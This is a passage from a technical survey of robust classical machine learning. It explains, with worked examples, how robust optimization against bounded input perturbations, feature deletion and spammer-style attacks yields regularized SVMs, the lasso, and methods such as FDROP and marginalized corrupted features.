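| Example | Margin | Hinge loss | Loss, 0.1 for each example | Loss, 0.3 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
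| Total | | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Separate budgets cut every margin by 0.3, but example A has a large enough margin that its loss does not increase. The shared budget adds 0.9 to the total loss, all from example C. It raises the loss more here because changing each example by 0.1 is only one way to distribute a total change of 0.3. With 1,000 examples, separate budgets of 0.1 can raise the loss more, adding up to 300, while a shared budget of 0.3 still adds 0.9.

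The shared budget matters when an ordinary SVM is read as a defence against spammers. Comparing gradients shows that the usual penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, gives the same solution as $c\|w\|$ with $c=\lambda\|w\|$, where $w$ is the trained weight vector. An SVM with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\|w\|=5$ is therefore optimal against changes that total 0.5 across the whole training set, or an average of 0.0005 per email if there are 1,000 emails. Allowing for a change of 0.1 in every email, as when a spammer rewrites a template, would take a shared budget of 100. But that budget would also let the adversary move a single email by 100, which no real spammer can do.

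The separability condition is necessary. Take two examples with one feature, one at $3$ with label $+1$ and the other at $-3$ with label $-1$, and let $c=1$. The penalized SVM has weight $1/3$ and its boundary at 0. In the min-max problem, a weight of $1/2$ with the same boundary gives both examples a margin of 1.5, and the adversary can reduce only one of these margins to 1, so the worst-case loss is zero. With a large enough weight, the worst-case loss is also zero for any boundary between $-2$ and $2$. The min-max problem therefore has many solutions, and the boundary at 0 is only one of those possible.

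Xu and colleagues also proved a more general version, in which the budget can be any bounded set of changes that is symmetric, meaning that the largest rise it allows in the score equals the largest fall. The penalty is then the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over that set. The result holds whether the adversary can divide the budget among the examples or must use it all on one. The symmetry condition excludes some realistic opponents, such as a spammer who can add words to a message but cannot remove those that sell the product.

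One of their examples is a set of photographs taken in changing light. The light shifts all pixels up or down together by up to $c_1$ in Euclidean length, while the differences between pixels change by at most a much smaller $c_2$. With two pixels, $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.1$, the penalty on $w=(1,1)$ is 1.41 and the penalty on $w=(1,-1)$ is 0.14. Ordinary regularization penalizes both classifiers equally, although the first depends on overall brightness and the second does not.

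"Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines" gives two ways to choose $c$, the bound on the total noise and the weight of the penalty, without cross-validation. If the distribution of the noise is known, $c$ can be the total that the noise stays below with, say, 95% probability. If only a rough prior for the total is available, $c$ can be its average, because the penalty is proportional to $c$. For example, if the total is equally likely to be 2 or 4, then $c=3$. Designers of spam filters rarely know enough about spammers to use either method.

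In a 2009 MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Bertsimas, *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems*, Fertis proved the SVM result independently and also derived regularized regression from robust least squares. Fertis then developed versions of logistic regression that are robust to errors in the inputs, the labels or both. These versions remained convex, and on artificial and real data they classified new examples more accurately than ordinary logistic regression. Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, applied robust optimization to SVMs that predict structured outputs. Their method outperformed the ordinary structural SVM on real data when the test distribution had drifted from the training distribution.

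### A separate budget for each feature

The lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, derived it from an adversary who has a separate budget for each feature. The errors in column $j$ of $X$ form a vector $\delta_j$, and its length may not exceed $c_j$. The worst-case residual is then

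$$\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|.$$

By perturbing column $j$, the adversary can move the predictions by at most $c_j|\beta_j|$. These moves add up if each column's error points along the residual, with its sign opposite to that of $\beta_j$. When the budgets $c_j$ are equal, the resulting problem is the lasso, again with an unsquared residual and a different coefficient.

El Ghaoui and Lebret's adversary has a limited total perturbation to divide among the features, and it does the most damage by dividing it in proportion to the weights. With weights 1 and 0.01, it barely perturbs the second feature, so a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the worst-case residual and there is little reason to remove it. The lasso's adversary perturbs every feature by the full amount. Even a tiny weight then adds $c$ per unit of weight to the worst-case residual, so a feature is worth using only if it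 reduces the residual by more than that.

Xu and colleagues used this to explain why the lasso produces zeros. A feature gets no weight if some allowed error would make it irrelevant. Let the target be $(3,4)$ and the only feature $(1,-0.5)$. The feature's component along the target has length 0.2, so an error of length 0.2 removes the correlation, and for any $c$ above 0.2 the best weight is zero. When there are several features, a feature gets no weight if an allowed error can make it perpendicular to the target and to all the features in use.

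Other budgets give other penalties. Bounding the column errors jointly by a norm gives the dual norm of $\beta$ as the penalty, so any norm can serve. An adversary who can make both column-by-column errors and errors over the whole table gives the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. (Bertsimas and Copenhaver print this with a bound on each single entry, which by a later example in the same paper does not give an exact penalty. The column-by-column bound does.)

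A robust solution can still be unstable, because the min-max problem limits the worst-case residual but not how far the weights move when the data change. If two features are nearly identical, for example, a small change in the data can switch the lasso from one to the other. Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, where "stable" means that its output barely changes if one training example is left out.

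### Generalization as a small disturbance

Xu and colleagues then applied their SVM theorem to ordinary learning, where there is no opponent and all examples come from the same distribution. A learning method is consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the training set grows. Earlier proofs that SVMs are consistent relied on measures of how rich the class of classifiers is or how stable the algorithm is. The new proof treats the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set.

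Draw $m$ training and $m$ test examples, and divide the input region into small boxes whose corners are at most $c$ apart. Pair each test example with an unused training example that has the same label and lies in the same box, if there is one. When $m$ is large, each box holds nearly equal numbers of both, so the fraction $\gamma$ left unpaired goes to zero. Every paired test example is a training example that has moved by at most $c$. Moving all $m$ training examples by $c$ raises the total loss by at most $mc\|w\|$, so the average test error satisfies

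$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \gamma+c\|w\|+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

The right side, apart from $\gamma$, is what a regularized SVM minimizes. If $c$ shrinks slowly enough as $m$ grows, consistency follows from this and known results about the hinge loss. Their proof for the lasso is similar. They show that the lasso's objective is the worst expected error over a family of distributions, one of which is a smoothed version of the data that converges to the true distribution.

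Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness is the reason regularized SVMs generalize well. Their proof supports this only in the limit of infinitely many examples, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. With two features between 0 and 1 and $c=0.1$, there are 450 boxes, counting the two labels separately, and their bound on the probability that $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1 falls below 1 only after about 250,000 examples. With ten features there are more than $10^{15}$ boxes. The bound therefore cannot explain why SVMs often do well with a few hundred examples and dozens of features.

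### Kernels and a theorem that failed

The SVM theorem also holds for kernels if the adversary changes the points $\Phi(x_i)$ that represent the inputs in the kernel's feature space, instead of changing the inputs $x_i$. The usual kernel SVM is then optimal against changes that total at most $c$, again provided the classes are not separable. This condition fails for the widely used Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$ with a suitable scale, because the training points are always separable in its feature space. The penalized loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Xu and colleagues point out.

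A real opponent changes the input $x$, so changes in $x$ have to be related to changes in $\Phi(x)$. The distance between $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$ is $\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}$. With the Gaussian kernel, changing the input by 0.1 moves $\Phi(x)$ by about 0.1, changing it by 1 moves $\Phi(x)$ by 0.89, and any change moves $\Phi(x)$ by less than $\sqrt{2}$. Protection in the feature space therefore also protects against small changes to the input. This requires a smooth kernel. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Even the smallest change then moves $\Phi(x)$ by $\sqrt{2}$, and the SVM can fit its training data perfectly while its predictions on new inputs are no better than guesses.

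In an appendix they claimed a theorem about kernels that depend only on distance, $k(x,x')=f(\|x-x'\|)$ with $f$ decreasing. According to the theorem, the highest score the adversary can reach by changing the input by up to $c$ equals the highest he can reach by moving $\Phi(x)$ by up to $\sqrt{2f(0)-2f(c)}$ in any direction.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, disproved this with a counterexample. It uses the Gaussian kernel and sets the weight vector to $\Phi(x)$. Every $\Phi(x')$ has length 1, so $x$ scores 1 and no other input scores higher. But an adversary who can move $\Phi(x)$ freely in the feature space can lengthen it, and for $c=1$ can reach a score of 1.89. The original proof wrongly assumed that the points $\Phi(x')$ come arbitrarily close to every point in the feature space. They all lie at distance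 1 from the origin, and only their weighted sums fill the space.

No other result in the paper uses the theorem, so the equivalence and the consistency proof still hold, as Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi acknowledge. The half of the theorem that says moving $\Phi(x)$ freely is at least as powerful as changing the input also holds, because its proof needs only the distance formula. In the counterexample, an input change of up to 1 can lower the score by 0.39, while the matching move in the feature space can lower it by 0.89. A kernel classifier trained against feature-space changes is therefore safe against the corresponding input changes, but it gives up accuracy to guard against points that no input can produce.

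### Budgets for moving probability

A later form of robust training, distributionally robust optimization, lets the adversary change the distribution of the data. He may choose any distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the training data. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose he can move inputs anywhere but cannot change labels. The worst-case average hinge loss of a linear classifier is then

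$$\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

Multiplying by $m$ gives the penalized SVM of Xu and colleagues with $c=m\varepsilon$. The upper bound has the same proof as before, but the classes no longer have to overlap, because this adversary can split an example and move a small part of it a long way. In the example with points at $3$ and $-3$ and weight $1/2$, a budget of $c=1$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.5$, and an adversary who has to move whole examples cannot cause any loss. An adversary who can split them raises the average loss to 0.245 by moving 1% of the total probability 50 units in the harmful direction. Moving smaller pieces further brings the loss arbitrarily close to the limit of 0.25.

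The regularized SVM is exactly optimal against an adversary who can move a small fraction of the data arbitrarily far. If the inputs are confined to a range, as pixel brightness is, the adversary can't do this, and the penalty gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Regression against a separate budget for each example

Adversarial training, the later practice of training a model on inputs altered to raise its own loss, usually gives each example its own budget. For linear regression with squared error this does not reduce to a penalty on the weights. If each input may change by up to $\varepsilon$ in some norm, and $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$, the worst-case total is

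$$\sum_{i=1}^m\bigl(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2=\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\sum_i|r_i|+m\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

The middle term depends on both the residuals and the weights, so the penalty on a large weight depends on how well the model fits. Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out when robustness is exactly equivalent to a penalty on the weights, for a range of losses and error sets. When each example has its own error budget, the equivalence holds if the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals or the largest of them, but not if it is one of the p-norms in between, such as the Euclidean norm.

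The length of the residual vector shows why the equivalence can fail. If the worst change adds 1 to each of four absolute residuals, the length goes from 6 to 8 when they all start at 3, but from 6 to about 7.2 when they start at 6, 0, 0 and 0. A penalty that depends only on the weights would add the same amount in both cases. For this loss, with each entry of $X$ off by at most $\lambda$, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst case adds between $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$ and $\sqrt m\,\lambda\|\beta\|_1$, where $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $m$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one. They also show that when the equivalence fails, the robust and penalized problems may have no solution in common, whatever the size of the penalty.

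The difference is clearest when a model has enough weights to fit every example exactly. With one example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, ridge regression minimizes $(1-\beta)^2+\lambda\beta^2$. This gives $\beta=1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls short of an exact fit for every positive $\lambda$. Adversarial training minimizes $(|1-\beta|+\varepsilon|\beta|)^2$, which gives $\beta=1$ when $\varepsilon<1$ and $\beta=0$ when $\varepsilon>1$. The same happens with more examples, because moving a residual slightly away from zero raises the middle term of the formula in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the saving from smaller weights is proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$. For small $\varepsilon$, the solution therefore fits every training example exactly, including any noise in the targets, and has the smallest dual norm of all exact fits.

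The same formula holds for kernel regression if the adversary moves $\Phi(x_i)$ by up to $\varepsilon$, except that the length of the weight vector in the feature space replaces $\|\beta\|_*$. By the half of Xu and colleagues' theorem that still holds, choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2f(0)-2f(c)}$ covers every change to the input of size up to $c$.

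## Classifiers trained against deleted, corrupted and shifted features

The robust models described so far limit how far an input can move, which suits deletion badly. Removing a word that occurs ten times in an email changes its count by 10, removing a word that occurs once changes it by 1, and an absent word can't be removed. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead limited the number of features that can disappear from each example, a method they named FDROP. Besides spam, they had in mind cameras with dead pixels and networks of unreliable sensors.

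### The worst K deletions

In FDROP the adversary may set up to $K$ features of each training example to zero, choosing them separately for each example, but cannot change the offset. A linear score is a sum, so feature $j$ contributes $y_iw_jx_{ij}$ to the margin of example $i$, and deleting the feature removes that amount. The worst deletion can therefore be found by sorting the contributions and removing the $K$ largest.

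Take an example with features $(1,1,1)$ and label $+1$, and let $K=1$:

| Weights | Margin | Margin after the worst deletion | Hinge loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2.5,\,0,\,0)$ | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary hinge loss is zero for both sets of weights. The SVM's penalty is also lower for the second set here, because its squared length is 2.75 against 6.25. The two methods give different weights when some features are stronger than others. Suppose the example is $(2,1,1)$ and no loss is allowed. The SVM's weights are $(0.33,0.17,0.17)$, with the largest on the strongest feature, and the worst deletion cuts the margin from 1 to 0.33. FDROP's weights are $(0.25,0.5,0.5)$, so each feature contributes 0.5, and the margin is 1.5 before the deletion and 1 after it.

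To train this classifier, the learner needs the adversary's best deletion in a form that a solver can handle. Let $a_j$ be 1 if he deletes feature $j$ and 0 if he leaves it. The largest amount he can take from the margin of example $i$ is

$$s_i=\max_a\ \sum_j a_j\,y_iw_jx_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_j\le1,\quad \sum_j a_j=K.$$

Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 changes nothing, since deleting the $K$ largest contributions whole is still best. (Globerson and Roweis require exactly $K$ deletions, which differs from "up to $K$" only if fewer than $K$ features have a contribution of zero or more.) The difficulty is that the formula multiplies the learner's unknowns $w_j$ by the adversary's unknowns $a_j$. The linear-programming dual separates them:

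$$s_i=\min_{z_i,v_i}\ Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge0.$$

Here $z_i$ is a threshold counted once for each deletion, and $v_{ij}$ is the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds it. With contributions of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and $K=2$, the adversary can remove a total contribution of 2. Setting $z_i=0.5$ gives $v_{ij}=1$ for the first feature and 0 for the others, so the sum is also $2\times0.5+1=2$.

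Both halves of the problem are now minimizations, so the learner can solve them together as one quadratic program:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,t,z,v}\quad&\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_iw\cdot x_i+t_i)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&t_i\ge Kz_i+\sum_jv_{ij},\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

FDROP has one $v_{ij}$ for every feature of every example, so 100 images of 784 pixels add 78,400 unknowns. This is why it suited only small problems.

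In the dual of the whole program, the best $w$ is a weighted sum of the training examples, as in an ordinary SVM, but each example enters the sum with up to $K$ features' worth of deletions, which can be fractional. For the example $(1,1,1)$ with $K=1$, FDROP's best weights are $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ and the adversary deletes a third of each feature. He has no reason to prefer one, because losing any of the three lowers the score by the same amount. With these partial deletions, the program no longer depends on the examples only through their inner products, so the usual way of adding kernels does not work. Globerson and Roweis left the kernel version open.

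### Deleting the same features everywhere

A dead pixel is missing from every image the camera takes, and a spammer who rewrites a template drops the same words from thousands of emails. A natural model of such cases has the adversary choose one set of $K$ features to delete from all the examples. FDROP also covers these cases, because its adversary chooses features separately for each example and can make the same choice every time, but it is more conservative than necessary.

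When all examples share one set of deletions, the learner's problem is still convex, but Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to solve it. If each example has its own deletions, the adversary can handle the examples separately by sorting each one's features. With a shared set, the adversary has to maximize a sum of hinge losses, each of which stays at zero until the margin falls below 1. Suppose three features contribute 3, 0 and 1 to the margin of email A, and 0, 1 and 0 to that of email B. Deleting only the first or only the third feature causes no loss, but deleting both lowers A's margin from 4 to 0 and causes a loss of 1. The adversary therefore can't judge features one by one, and the only sure method is to try every set. With 57 features and $K=10$ there are 43 billion sets, and $K$ often had to be about 10 in Globerson and Roweis's experiments.

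### What the FDROP experiments tested

Globerson and Roweis first generated synthetic data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from the test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose steadily, while the error of FDROP with $K=1$ stayed roughly constant.

Next they used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and chose 12 pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, that an SVM trained on little data confuses more than 5% of the time. They trained on 50 intact images of each digit and tested on 300 images from which they had deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels. FDROP's error grew more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels. They also displayed the worst 50-pixel deletions, which removed the strokes that distinguish one digit from the other, so that a five resembled a three and a nine resembled a seven. FDROP therefore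 guards partly against damage that would also mislead a human reader.

For spam, they used the public Spambase collection (4,601 emails, 57 features) and 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox (185 features). They trained on only 50 emails. On Spambase, FDROP beat the SVM even with no features deleted. On the private emails, it did better until about 20 features were deleted, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

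The digit and spam tests deleted features at random, whereas training assumed an adversary who deletes the most damaging ones. The best $K$ was therefore much smaller than the number of deleted pixels, for example 25 when 50 were missing from images of 4 and 7. Globerson and Roweis also chose $K$ on separate examples with the same amount of deletion as the test set, but the owner of a spam filter has no such examples. FDROP's lead on undeleted Spambase emails suggests that some of its advantage came from better regularization on tiny training sets. The tests don't measure how FDROP performs against a spammer who removes the words that mark his emails as spam, and the method does not cover spammers who add innocent words.

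### Features with unequal values

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, gave each feature a value $v_j$ that stands for its importance, and let the adversary delete any set whose total value is at most $N$. If $V$ is the total value of all the features, at least $P=V-N$ always survives. In a medical diagnosis system, for instance, $v_j$ could be the price of a test. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) extended the work in a journal paper of the same title, with the training problem

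$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,b,\xi}\quad&\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad&y_i\Bigl(b+\sum_{j\in J}w_jx_{ij}\Bigr)\ge\frac{V(J)}{P}-\xi_i\ \text{ for every allowed surviving set } J,\\ &\xi_i\ge0,\quad |w_j|\le C,\end{aligned}$$

where $V(J)$ is the total value of the features in $J$. The required margin grows with what survives. With four features of value 1 and $N=2$, it is 1 when two features are left, 1.5 when three are left and 2 when all four are. The classifier therefore also has to do better when the adversary does less than his worst.

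FDROP penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, whereas Dekel and Shamir cap the size of each weight at $C$. A squared penalty still lets the learner put most of the weight on one highly predictive feature, and the lasso's penalty encourages this even more. The cap forces the learner to spread weight over many features. With the cap, if features lie between $-1$ and 1, deleting $k$ of them can lower the score by at most $kC$.

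The full linear program has a constraint for every surviving set of features, over 43 billion per email in the example above. Dekel and Shamir shorten it with the same duality step as FDROP. The short version lets the adversary delete fractions of features. If every value is 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number, this does not help the adversary and the result is exact. With other values it can help. For example, if two features are worth 10 each and the budget is 15, the adversary can delete only one whole feature, but one and a half if fractions are allowed. The classifier is then trained against a slightly too strong adversary, and the average loss at the optimum rises by at most $C$.

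Dekel and colleagues also bound the error rate on new examples after the worst deletions, assuming that the examples come from the training distribution before the adversary alters them. For example, a classifier might have no offset, no weight above 1, and 57 features that range from $-1$ to 1 and are each assigned a value of 1, with the adversary able to delete up to 10 of them. If all 4,000 training emails keep the required margin after the worst deletion, the error rate on new emails is at most about 7.5%, with 95% confidence. With 400 training emails, the bound is 54%, which is too high to be useful.

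### An online version

The short linear program still has about as many unknowns as there are entries in the training table, and on MNIST it needed a server with 16 GB of memory. The alternative is a modified Perceptron, which reads one example at a time. For each example, the adversary deletes the set of features whose loss leaves the largest shortfall from the required margin. If there is any shortfall, the algorithm adds a small step $\tau y x_j$ to the weight of every surviving feature and $\tau y$ to the offset, then clips every weight to the range $[-C, C]$. The final classifier uses the average of the weights from all steps.

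Let the weights be $(0.9,0.2,0.1)$ with offset 0, and let the example be $(1,1,1)$ with label $+1$. Each feature has value 1, and $N=1$, $C=1$ and $\tau=0.2$. With all the features present, the margin is 1.2 and the requirement is 1.5, a shortfall of 0.3. Without the first feature, the margin is 0.3 and the requirement is 1, a shortfall of 0.7, so the adversary deletes that feature. The update adds 0.2 to the offset and to the weights of the two remaining features, which gives weights $(0.9,0.4,0.3)$ and offset 0.2. If the same example returns, the worst shortfall is 0.1.

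### How Dekel, Shamir and Xiao's methods performed

Dekel and Shamir's simplest test had 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features and wrong labels on a fifth of them. They then added two exact copies of the recorded label as features. With one copy missing at test time, both the SVM and the linear program made no errors. With both missing, the SVM's error rate rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, because nearly all its weight was on the copies. The linear program's error rate was 22%, against a best possible rate of about 20%. Dekel and Shamir had helped the linear program by giving each copy a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1, which marked the copies as the riskiest features to rely on.

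They repeated FDROP's protocol, with 50 training examples and random deletion, on spam and on the digits 4 and 7. The linear program's error rates were clearly lower than those Globerson and Roweis had reported. In a further test, a greedy adversary who knew the classifier chose the deletions for each test example, removing the most useful features first. This adversary is much closer to the opponent in the model, and the SVM's error rose quickly against it.

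The journal paper has the broadest comparison. It includes the greedy adversary and a faster version of FDROP that Teo and colleagues developed as part of their method for general transformations. The corruption columns are from a test that replaced the chosen features with random noise.

| Data | Features | Deletion | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | Robust methods level, all ahead of the SVM | No clear difference between any of the methods |
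| Spam | 57 | Level with FDROP, ahead of the SVM | Level with FDROP, ahead of the SVM |
| USPS digits, 45 pairs | 256 | Ahead of FDROP and the SVM | Ahead of FDROP and the SVM |
| MNIST digits, 45 pairs | 784 | Ahead of FDROP and the SVM | Ahead of FDROP and the SVM |

Dekel and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that images have many overlapping features, so there is more to gain from spreading the weight. Another possible explanation is that their own methods used the importance values $v_j$ in training, while FDROP counts every feature as 1. They set each $v_j$ by how well a threshold on that feature alone predicts the label, and measured the test adversary's limit in these values. On spam the values were nearly equal and the methods tied, while on MNIST the values were very unequal. But the linear program also outperformed FDROP under FDROP's own protocol, which did not use these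 values, so they are unlikely to account for the whole advantage.

With equal feature values on MNIST, even a small $N$ let the adversary ruin every classifier they tried. They defend unequal values by saying that an engineer could protect important pixels with more reliable sensors. That is reasonable for a camera but backwards for spam, because the words that most clearly mark a message as spam are the ones a spammer most wants to remove, and giving those words high values assumes they are hard for him to change.

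Of their two methods, the linear program was more accurate against deletion and the online version against corruption. They do not claim that either method stops a spammer permanently. A spammer can keep damaging features until the filter needs new ones, and spreading the weight over more features only delays this.

### When the adversary chooses the new values

In the corruption model, the adversary chooses which features to corrupt, but their new values are random. The classifier loses whatever those features contributed, as it would if they were deleted. The random values do less additional harm than values chosen by the adversary could, because random errors partly cancel. If features lie between $-1$ and 1, the noise has mean zero and no weight exceeds $C$ in magnitude, then there is at most an $\epsilon$ probability that noise in $N$ features pushes the score more than $C\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\epsilon)}$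 below what the uncorrupted features give. With $C=0.1$, $N=50$ and $\epsilon=1\%$, that distance is 2.1. An adversary who could choose the values could push the score up to 5 below.

If feature values have no limits, corrupting one feature with a nonzero weight is enough to give a linear classifier any score. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, defend against this by voting. For example, they might split 900 features into nine groups of 100 and train a classifier on each. Four corrupted features can then spoil at most four votes, so the vote is still correct if the other five classifiers are right. On a task of recognizing italic letters with 25 classifiers, the error rate was about 6%, and it was guaranteed to be at most about 10% on the test data with five features corrupted in any way. The drawback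 is that each classifier uses only a small part of the input.

### Shifting malicious examples towards legitimate ones

In FDROP and the methods of Dekel and colleagues, the adversary can damage legitimate examples as well as malicious ones. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) models two kinds of attack. The adversary can change only malicious examples, but can increase feature values as well as reduce them.

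In the free-range attack he knows only the lowest and highest value that each feature can take. He may move every feature a fraction $C_f$ of the way to either end:

$$C_f(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\le\delta_{ij}\le C_f(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij}).$$

The earlier filter has weight 1 on "prize", weight $-1$ on "meeting" and offset $-0.5$, so a spam email that contains "prize" twice and no "meeting" scores 1.5. If counts run from 0 to 4 and $C_f=0.5$, the spammer can lower "prize" by 1 and raise "meeting" by 2, which reduces the score to $-1.5$. At $C_f=1$, the spammer can remove "prize" and raise "meeting" to 4 whatever the email contained. Every malicious example then moves to the same worst-case point, and the classifier learns nothing from the content of its spam.

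The restrained attack assumes that a message loses its use to the spammer as he changes it. For each malicious example there is a target $x_i^t$, such as the average legitimate email, and he may move each feature only towards the target, by at most

$$|\delta_{ij}|\le C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x_{ij}^t-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x_{ij}^t|}\right)|x_{ij}^t-x_{ij}|.$$

The constants $C_\delta$ and $C_\xi$ lie between 0 and 1. A larger $C_\delta$ restrains long moves more, and $C_\xi$ scales all moves down together. With $C_\xi=1$, these are the shares of the distance that he may cover for three moves of the same length:

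| Present value | Target | Share with $C_\delta=0.5$ | Share with $C_\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The limit depends on where zero is on the scale, which is awkward for word counts. With $C_\delta=1$, the spammer can't completely remove a word that legitimate mail never contains. He also can't add a word that his message lacks, which rules out the padding with innocent words that Dalvi and colleagues described.

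For both attacks the worst change is again a linear program for fixed weights, so duality gives a quadratic program. Under the restrained attack, let $m_{ij}$ be the longest allowed move of feature $j$, with its sign. The worst fall in the score is then $\sum_j\max(0,-w_jm_{ij})$, since the adversary makes only the moves that lower it. The program that Zhou and colleagues print differs only when a feature already equals its target. Their constraint then places no limit on the feature's change, so the program must give that feature zero weight to avoid an unlimited loss. As printed, the program would give zero weight to a word that never occurs in legitimate mail as soon as one spam email lacked it, although the word is a perfect sign of spam. The formula with $m_{ij}$ avoids this because $m_{ij}$ is zero when a feature equals its target.

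In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues moved each malicious test example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. They made this test attack different from both training models to avoid favouring their method. They compared the method with an ordinary SVM and with one that learns the outline of a single class. They found that the optimal classifier can be too pessimistic when real attacks are much weaker than the model assumes. Training against the restrained attack gave the more robust performance over a wide range of attack strengths. At full strength, the test attack turns each malicious example into an exact copy of a legitimate one, so no classifier can tell them apart.

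### Worst-case and random deletion

If features go missing by accident, the worst case is a poor estimate of the harm. Suppose 100 features contribute to a margin of 11.8, with ten contributing 1 each and the other ninety 0.02 each. Deleting the ten largest contributors leaves a margin of 1.8, while deleting ten features at random leaves 10.6 on average.

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, train against the average instead. One could make many randomly damaged copies of each training example and train on them all, but for some losses there is a formula for the average over infinitely many copies. Suppose each feature independently becomes zero with probability $q$, and otherwise grows by a factor $1/(1-q)$ so that its mean stays the same. The expected squared error of a linear model is then

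$$(w\cdot x-y)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_jw_j^2x_j^2.$$

(Their formula for the best weights uses $q(1-q)$ instead of $q/(1-q)$, which does not match this definition of the damage.) For the example $(1,1,1)$ with target 1, the weights $(1,0,0)$ and $(\frac13,\frac13,\frac13)$ both fit exactly. With $q=0.5$, the extra term is 1 for the first and $\frac13$ for the second, so random deletion also favours spreading the weight. Unlike the ridge penalty, the extra term is larger for features with large values. For the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, the average is a product with one factor per feature. For the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, they minimize an upper bound on the average.

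Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, regularizes a neural network by deleting units at random during training. A deep network is not linear, so it has no exact formula like the one for linear models, and training has to sample the deletions. The linear formula can also serve as regularization when nothing is missing at test time. On Amazon product reviews, van der Maaten and colleagues used it to cut the test error by up to 22%. The best deletion rate was 80% or 90%, probably because few of the words in a review express an opinion.

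They also compared their method with FDROP on all ten MNIST digits, training on the full set of 60,000 images and deleting test pixels at random. With half the pixels missing, averaging over deletions lowered the error by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. The averaged logistic loss beat FDROP at every level of deletion, and FDROP improved only modestly on an ordinary SVM. Without protection against deletion, the SVM's hinge loss did better than the other three, so the choice of loss does not explain this result.

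Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that it is better to prepare for the average case than for the worst. Their evidence is good for accidental deletion, and their method takes far less computation to train. They did not test it against an adversary who chooses the deletions, such as Dekel and colleagues' greedy adversary, saying that this case is much rarer in practice. Adversarial deletion is rare for sensors, but a spammer who can see which words a filter penalizes has no reason to delete words at random.

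## Training for known transformations of the input

A handwritten 4 is still a 4 after it moves one pixel to the left or tilts by a few degrees, but these small changes can alter the pixel values a great deal. Simard, Le Cun and Denker note in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* that when a 3 moves upwards, a pixel at the top middle of the image changes from black to white three times. During the 1990s, researchers in character recognition found several ways to give a learner information about which changes preserve the label. They were not modelling an opponent, but their work led to a min-max formula that also covers feature deletion.

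### Virtual examples

The simplest method adds transformed copies of the training examples, called virtual examples, to the training set. It works with any learning algorithm. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues name two drawbacks: the designer has to choose how many copies to make and how far to distort them, and the copies are so similar to the originals that they slow training and add little information.

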